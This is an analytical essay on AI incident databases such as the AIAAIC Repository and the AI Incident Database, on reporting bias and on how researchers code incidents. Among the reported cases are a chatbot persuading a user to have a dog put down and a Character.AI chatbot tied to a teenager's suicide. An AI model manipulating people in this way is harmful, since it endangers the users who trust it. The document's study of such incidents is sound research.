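The 2026 edition also added figures from the OECD's monitor, which recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. The monitor's software found more incidents that January than the AI Incident Database's editors had listed for all of 2025. At the average rate, it would reach about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the editors' total. The gap mostly reflects the difference between software and editors, and is little evidence of the amount of harm.

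Stanford HAI finds it somewhat reassuring that both databases show a sharp increase. But both depend heavily on the news and will rise together if journalists write more about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events to match. Until it finishes, a chart from 2020 to 2026 may mix two ways of counting.

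Most of this is left out when others repeat the numbers. In May 2025, the Kenyan newspaper The Star published an infographic on the AI Index's 233 incidents. In *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024* (2025), Wanyoike called the increase a "dramatic rise" that "points to growing challenges around the safe and ethical deployment of AI".

Our World in Data, a widely used statistics site, first charted AI incidents using the Repository's figures for 2012 to 2021, as Baselight's copy of the dataset, *Number Of AI Incidents And Controversies, 2012–2021 (AI Index, 2023)*, shows. The site later switched to the AI Incident Database, but its *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) kept "controversies" in the title. It also kept two examples from the Repository's time, the faked Ukrainian video and the monitoring of prisoners' calls in the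 United States. The April 2026 update, *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), describes the new data accurately but still has "controversies" in its title, so a reader could easily think the chart includes the disputes AIAAIC collects. Anyone citing the chart can check its source line to see which database it uses.

### What a rising count can show

A count of recorded incidents depends on three things:

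recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The databases supply only the left-hand side, the count. Suppose the use of AI grew 13-fold between 2012 and 2021 and the share of harms recorded doubled. The count would rise 26-fold even if AI was as safe per use as before. If use grew 52-fold and the share recorded stayed the same, a 26-fold rise would mean AI had become twice as safe per use. The figures for use and recording are invented, but the Repository's data can't rule out either case.

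The share recorded depends on reporting bias, the gap between what happens and what gets into the record. According to the AI Incident Database's guide, wealthy countries, famous companies and spectacular events are likely to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations are likely to be missed. Some of the bias also comes from what editors choose to work on. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, of which at least 15, about a tenth, concern Kosovo. That share reflects Atherton's search rather than a sudden surge of AI harm in Kosovo, because fake videos around an election there had led Atherton to look at the local press and then work backwards through older coverage.

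Totals for past years grow when editors add older incidents. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021, which raised the 2021 total five years late. The AI Incident Database has a public chart of reporting lag, but it measures the time from an incident to the first published report, and editors may take much longer to add the case to the database.

A rising count shows that the public record of alleged harm is growing, and individual entries can prove that a kind of failure is possible. The count can also serve as a rough minimum. If the entries are accurate, at least that many events happened, and probably many more. But a rising count can't establish that AI is becoming more dangerous to use, or that one country or company is safer than another.

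Other measures can give different results. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This measure corrects for growth in AI coverage but not for growth in AI use. A survey of businesses by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey found that the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey can give a rate because it covers a known number of organisations, but it relies on companies to notice and admit their own failures, and it excludes China.

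The AI Incident Database's guide tells researchers not to present counts as safety rates without a good measure of use, and it also asks for a clear account of coverage bias. Both are necessary, because dividing by use doesn't correct for harms that never reach the database. Suppose two companies' systems each make a million decisions. The first company's system causes 100 harms, and half of them are recorded. The second's causes 200, but it works in a country with a weak press, and only a tenth of them are recorded. The database would show 50 incidents for the first company and 20 for the second, so the more harmful company would appear less than half as dangerous, even after dividing by use.

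Nobody knows those shares when reporting is voluntary. A true rate would require every operator of a given kind of system to report every event above a fixed threshold and how much the system was used, in miles driven or decisions made. It would also require some check that operators report every such event.

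## Using the entries as research evidence

Researchers can use the Repository's entries as case studies of how AI goes wrong, who is responsible and what happens afterwards, but not to calculate rates of harm. They choose a question, filter the entries, remove duplicates, go back to the original sources and code each case by assigning it to categories. They then check how far the coders agree and state what the sample can't show.

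Two studies from 2025 show how researchers use the Repository's entries and what can go wrong. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, by researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, covers 202 privacy and ethical incidents from the Repository. Li and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, cover 499 incidents involving generative AI (which produces text, images, audio or video) from the Repository and the AI Incident Database.

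### Choosing and filtering the cases

The Waterloo researchers wanted to know what types of incident occur and what contributes to them, a question that case studies can answer. On 23 September 2024 they downloaded the 622 entries with occurrence dates in 2023 or 2024. They took the 126 that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy issues and the 84 it had labelled as ethical ones, 210 in all. Eleven of these had the same ID as another, probably because one entry can have both labels. Weekly checks until 1 November added six new entries, and the researchers dropped three that described a system without any verified harm, risk or public concern. That leaves 210 − 11 + 6 − 3 = 202. (The paper gives a total of 206 before the last step, which is one too many.)

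Filtering by label is quick but can miss many relevant entries. The researchers read 20 random entries with neither label, and 12 fitted the study's definitions. If that proportion held for all 400 or so unlabelled entries, the filter missed about 250 relevant cases, more than the study analysed. Because the sample was small, the true number could be anywhere from about 160 to 330.

The researchers kept their sample because the 12 cases showed the same patterns as the labelled ones. This reasonably supports their list of categories, since the extra cases added no new ones, but it is weaker support for their percentages, which could change considerably with 250 more cases.

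Li and colleagues avoided this problem by reviewing both databases by hand and keeping only the incidents in which generative AI was at fault. This takes much longer, but it doesn't depend on anyone else's labels. Combining databases also creates duplicates, which researchers can't find by matching IDs because each database has its own numbering.

The Repository may also contain duplicates. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies, governments and others responded to 1,060 Repository incidents. It cites entry A1673 for FaceApp's release of a photo filter that critics called racist, and A1674 for FaceApp's withdrawal of the same filter. This could be an error in the paper or two entries on one case. Sorting the entries by company, system and date would bring such pairs together, and a researcher could then read both to decide whether they cover the same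 case.

The type of entry a study includes also matters. Xiao and colleagues used every complete incident entry submitted before December 2024. Their total is close to the 1,009 incidents that Agarwal and Nene counted in September 2024, so the sample probably leaves out AIAAIC's issue entries, which include many long-running disputes.

### Reading and coding them

An AIAAIC page summarizes other people's reporting. The Waterloo researchers saved the AIAAIC page for each case and coded its text. They found no cause for 15 incidents, no information on who had revealed 14, and no consequence for 18. The articles that AIAAIC links to may have contained some of these details. It is safer to collect the linked articles as well as the summaries, as Xiao and colleagues did.

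Even the original articles go out of date. Xiao and colleagues found that few of the lawsuits in their sample were resolved during the study, so cases listed as "no compensation" in their data may still lead to compensation. A researcher should search for later news on each case and record the date of the search.

Coding the entries requires a codebook, a written list of categories with definitions, because people describe the same thing in different words. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) describes a classroom exercise in which one question asked for an incident's domain. The answers included "Self-driving", "AVs", "Transport" and "Transportation". Counting these answers without grouping them could split one subject into four categories.

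For each incident, Li and colleagues recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. When a case was unclear, they assumed the worst. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down. Nobody could tell from the report whether this was the wrong decision, so the coders treated it as wrong and the user as seriously harmed. This rule keeps the coding consistent, but it means the results include some harms that may never have happened. That is awkward because the paper defines existing risks as those that people have already seen cause harm.

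In both of the main studies, two researchers coded the cases independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Li and colleagues practised on a random tenth of the sample first. Neither paper's description of its method includes how often the coders agreed before the discussion, so a reader can't tell how much the results depended on judgement. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated before the discussion, would have shown this.

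In the study by Xiao and colleagues, three people coded a test set of 200 incidents and agreed 93% of the time on what action followed the harm and 90% of the time on who took it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then matched the human labels 87% and 79% of the time, respectively, and the researchers used it to code the remaining incidents.

An accuracy of 87% is good enough for common categories but may not be for rare ones. The study found that victims received compensation in 65 of the 1,060 incidents, or 6%. If the model's 13% error rate applied equally to every category, about 138 incidents would have the wrong label for compensation, more than twice the number of cases found. Errors may be much rarer for compensation, since a payment is easy to recognise, but the error rate for that category needs to be measured separately. Labelling errors would have less effect on the finding that the party responsible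 made a public statement in 541 incidents, or 51%.

### What the two studies found

Fake content, including impersonation and sexual images made without consent, was the most common type of incident in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, accounting for 78 of the 202 cases (39%). Decisions by organisations contributed to 117 cases (58%). In 81 cases, people had not been properly informed or asked for consent. Technical faults such as errors and bias contributed to only 25 (12%). An incident could have several causes, so these counts overlap.

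People outside the organisations involved revealed most of the incidents. Victims and the general public revealed 76, and journalists, authorities and independent researchers revealed 108. Developers, organisations using AI and the owners of large datasets revealed 13 (6%), although the paper's discussion gives their share as below 5%. Whistleblowers and well-meaning hackers revealed five.

The researchers conclude that developers and users of AI report too few of their own incidents. This is very likely true, but the Repository is a poor source for measuring it. AIAAIC builds its collection from public sources and looks especially for cases of secrecy, so the Repository would contain few voluntary disclosures even if companies made more. The researchers partly concede this, saying the Repository's focus may explain why most of their cases occurred after deployment.

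Their claim of a "notable shift" from earlier literature is harder to defend. They found concrete harm in 90 incidents (45%), whereas earlier literature emphasised harms such as job losses, and they suggest that incidents themselves may be changing. But they had no earlier sample coded in the same way, and the Repository includes controversies in which nobody was hurt, which would lower the share of incidents with concrete harm in any year.

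The study's stated limits are that it covers only two years and only public cases, that the reports may be incomplete or untrue, and that the researchers' backgrounds in privacy, security and deceptive design may have influenced their reading.

Li and colleagues found that 301 of their 499 incidents (60%) involved how people used a system. Of those, 198 (40% of all incidents) involved malicious use, such as fraud, political deepfakes or fake pornography. Problems in development and testing appeared in 118 incidents, including 56 cases of hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact. Design problems appeared in 112, mostly over how developers collected and used data. Only nine involved how a company released its system.

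Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system, such as the subjects of fake images. Li and colleagues argue that testing what a model can do mainly protects its users, and that protecting everyone else also requires public disclosure, education about AI and careful regulation.

They think that deepfakes may be overreported because they are sensational and easy to understand. Problems with training data and safeguards may be underreported because companies don't have to disclose them, and people hide unauthorised use of AI at work or university. Overreporting deepfakes would raise the recorded share of malicious use and of victims who never used the system. Li and colleagues add that slow harms such as addiction and weaker critical thinking, which these databases tend to miss, may fall mostly on users. The finding is therefore strong evidence that generative AI harms bystanders,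 but weaker evidence that it harms them more than it harms users.

In the preprint's abstract, Li and colleagues wrote that most reported incidents "are caused by" issues of use. They changed this to "are associated with" in the published version. The new wording is more accurate because news reports seldom establish a cause. They also published the coded dataset, so other researchers can check their coding decisions or apply different rules.

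### From facial recognition to deepfakes

Two earlier papers used similar methods, and the Repository was probably the source for both. Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 incidents for "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022), about systems that don't work. Lee and colleagues reviewed 321 for "Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!" (2024), a taxonomy of AI privacy risks. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* cites both papers when it calls the Repository the largest collection of its kind, and cites Lee and colleagues as a model for its own selection of cases.

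The subjects in the Repository seem to have moved from surveillance and facial recognition towards deepfakes and chatbots. Among the examples Xiao and colleagues discuss, low-numbered entries include Swedish police using Clearview AI's facial recognition (A0307), the exam-monitoring software Proctorio (A0473) and a product that tracked workers' moods (A0515). High-numbered entries include deepfake pornography in South Korean schools (A1727), a man accused of stalking a woman with fake nude images and chatbots (A1736), and a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot (A1781). These examples are only illustrations, and entry numbers don't reliably follow the dates of events. The 2017 FaceApp filter, for example, has a number close to that of the South Korean deepfakes.

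Each study used a different rule to choose its cases, so comparing them by date may not reveal the trend.

| Study | Incidents | Which cases it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues (2022) | 283 | Failures of AI systems | A taxonomy of failures |
| Lee and colleagues (2024) | 321 | Privacy incidents | A taxonomy of privacy risks |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) | 202 | Entries from 2023–24 labelled privacy or ethics | 39% involved fake content |
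| Li and colleagues (2025) | 499 | Generative AI at fault, from two databases | 40% involved malicious use |
| Xiao and colleagues (2025) | 1,060 | All complete incident entries before December 2024 | 51% led to a statement from the party responsible |

Li and colleagues' sample can't show that generative AI has become a larger part of the problem, because it includes only generative AI cases. The 39% and 40% in the table aren't independent confirmation of each other, because one figure counts fake content and the other malicious use, and the two samples very probably share many entries.

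Li and colleagues' own comparison with earlier work has a similar problem. Velázquez and colleagues (2024) studied 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harmed the person using the system and that most harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people other than the user and that malicious use was the most common single failure, though it accounted for only 40% of incidents. They attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI, and cite a study of speech generators that also found that most harms fell on people other than the user. They may be right, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents and Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand, so some of the difference could come from the method.

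A better test would use a single dated copy of the Repository. A researcher could calculate each technology's share of the entries for each year of occurrence. Shares correct for the collection's growth, but not for changes in AIAAIC's interests or labels. To correct for changing labels, the researcher could take 100 random entries from each year and code them all with one codebook. With samples of that size, a share of 40% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large change.

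### What the press leaves out

The Repository and similar databases depend on media coverage and voluntary submissions, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* notes. An incident is therefore more likely to be included if it happens where journalists cover technology and is reported in a language that the editors or submitters read.

*AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) examined 150 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that most had happened in the United States, China and the United Kingdom. There seem to be no equivalent figures for the Repository. A count by country would not by itself measure the bias, because countries that use a lot of AI should have more incidents. The Repository does include cases from Spain, Taiwan and South Korea, but the examples Xiao and colleagues give from them led to a fine or a new law. A complaint that no authority took up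 would be harder for an editor in London to find.

Harms that are easy to see are also more likely to be recorded. Anyone can see a fake video of a politician, but someone denied a loan by an algorithm may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Xiao and colleagues warn that private action by victims and undisclosed changes inside companies are likely to be missing too.

A few prolific contributors can also bias a database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports to the AI Incident Database, while most contributors had submitted only one. AIAAIC doesn't publish its submitters' names, so researchers can't check whether the Repository has the same pattern.

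To reduce these biases, researchers can count their sample by country, language of source and type of harm before they analyse it, and report results for each large group separately. For countries with few entries, they can search the local press, court records and regulators' decisions in the local language. Interviews and surveys can reach people whose experiences never became news.

Comparing two databases can also give a rough idea of how much is missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations:

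estimated total = (cases in A × cases in B) ÷ cases in both

Suppose the Repository had 200 cases of wrongful facial recognition matches, the AI Incident Database had 150, and 100 were in both. The estimated total number of cases would be (200 × 150) ÷ 100 = 300. The two databases together would have 250 different cases, so about 50 would be missing from both. The formula assumes that being in one database doesn't make a case more likely to be in the other. But famous cases tend to get into both and obscure ones into neither, so the true number missing is probably higher than the estimate.

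The entries are still not a representative sample. Aviation has collected voluntary safety reports for decades, yet *The Agent Incident Registry* points out that NASA warns that the reports in its system can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. A careful study of the Repository will therefore report a result as "39% of the entries we selected", not "39% of AI incidents".

### Teaching and policy

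Agarwal and Nene list educators and policymakers among the people the Repository is meant to serve. The classroom exercise described in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* used the AI Incident Database, but it would also work with the Repository. Students had to say which domain an incident belonged to and who was partly responsible for it. With the Repository, they could compare their answers with AIAAIC's entries for sector, developer and deployer.

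The evidence that AIAAIC's work is used in policy consists mostly of listings and citations. The OECD includes the Repository in its catalogue of tools but does not endorse it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks drawn from many published frameworks, includes AIAAIC's harms taxonomy among its sources because experts suggested it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also cites the taxonomy. The report was written by 100 experts, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. Pownall and Kanayama complain that page 183 mislabels the taxonomy as one of hazards, which seems fair even though Pownall helped to write the taxonomy. It allows for potential harms, but its main purpose is to classify damage from past events. An official who relied on the report's description could overlook the taxonomy when looking for evidence of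 present harm.

Citations alone don't show that the Repository has influenced a government's decisions. Better evidence would be something like an impact assessment or a committee report in which officials explained how its entries had affected their choice. Laws do change after the events it records. Xiao and colleagues found new laws or policies, including companies' internal policies, after 79 of their 1,060 incidents. South Korea, for example, banned the possession and viewing of sexually exploitative deepfakes after the journalist Ko Narin exposed their spread in schools. But Ko's reporting, rather than AIAAIC's record of the case, led to the public outcry and a government investigation.
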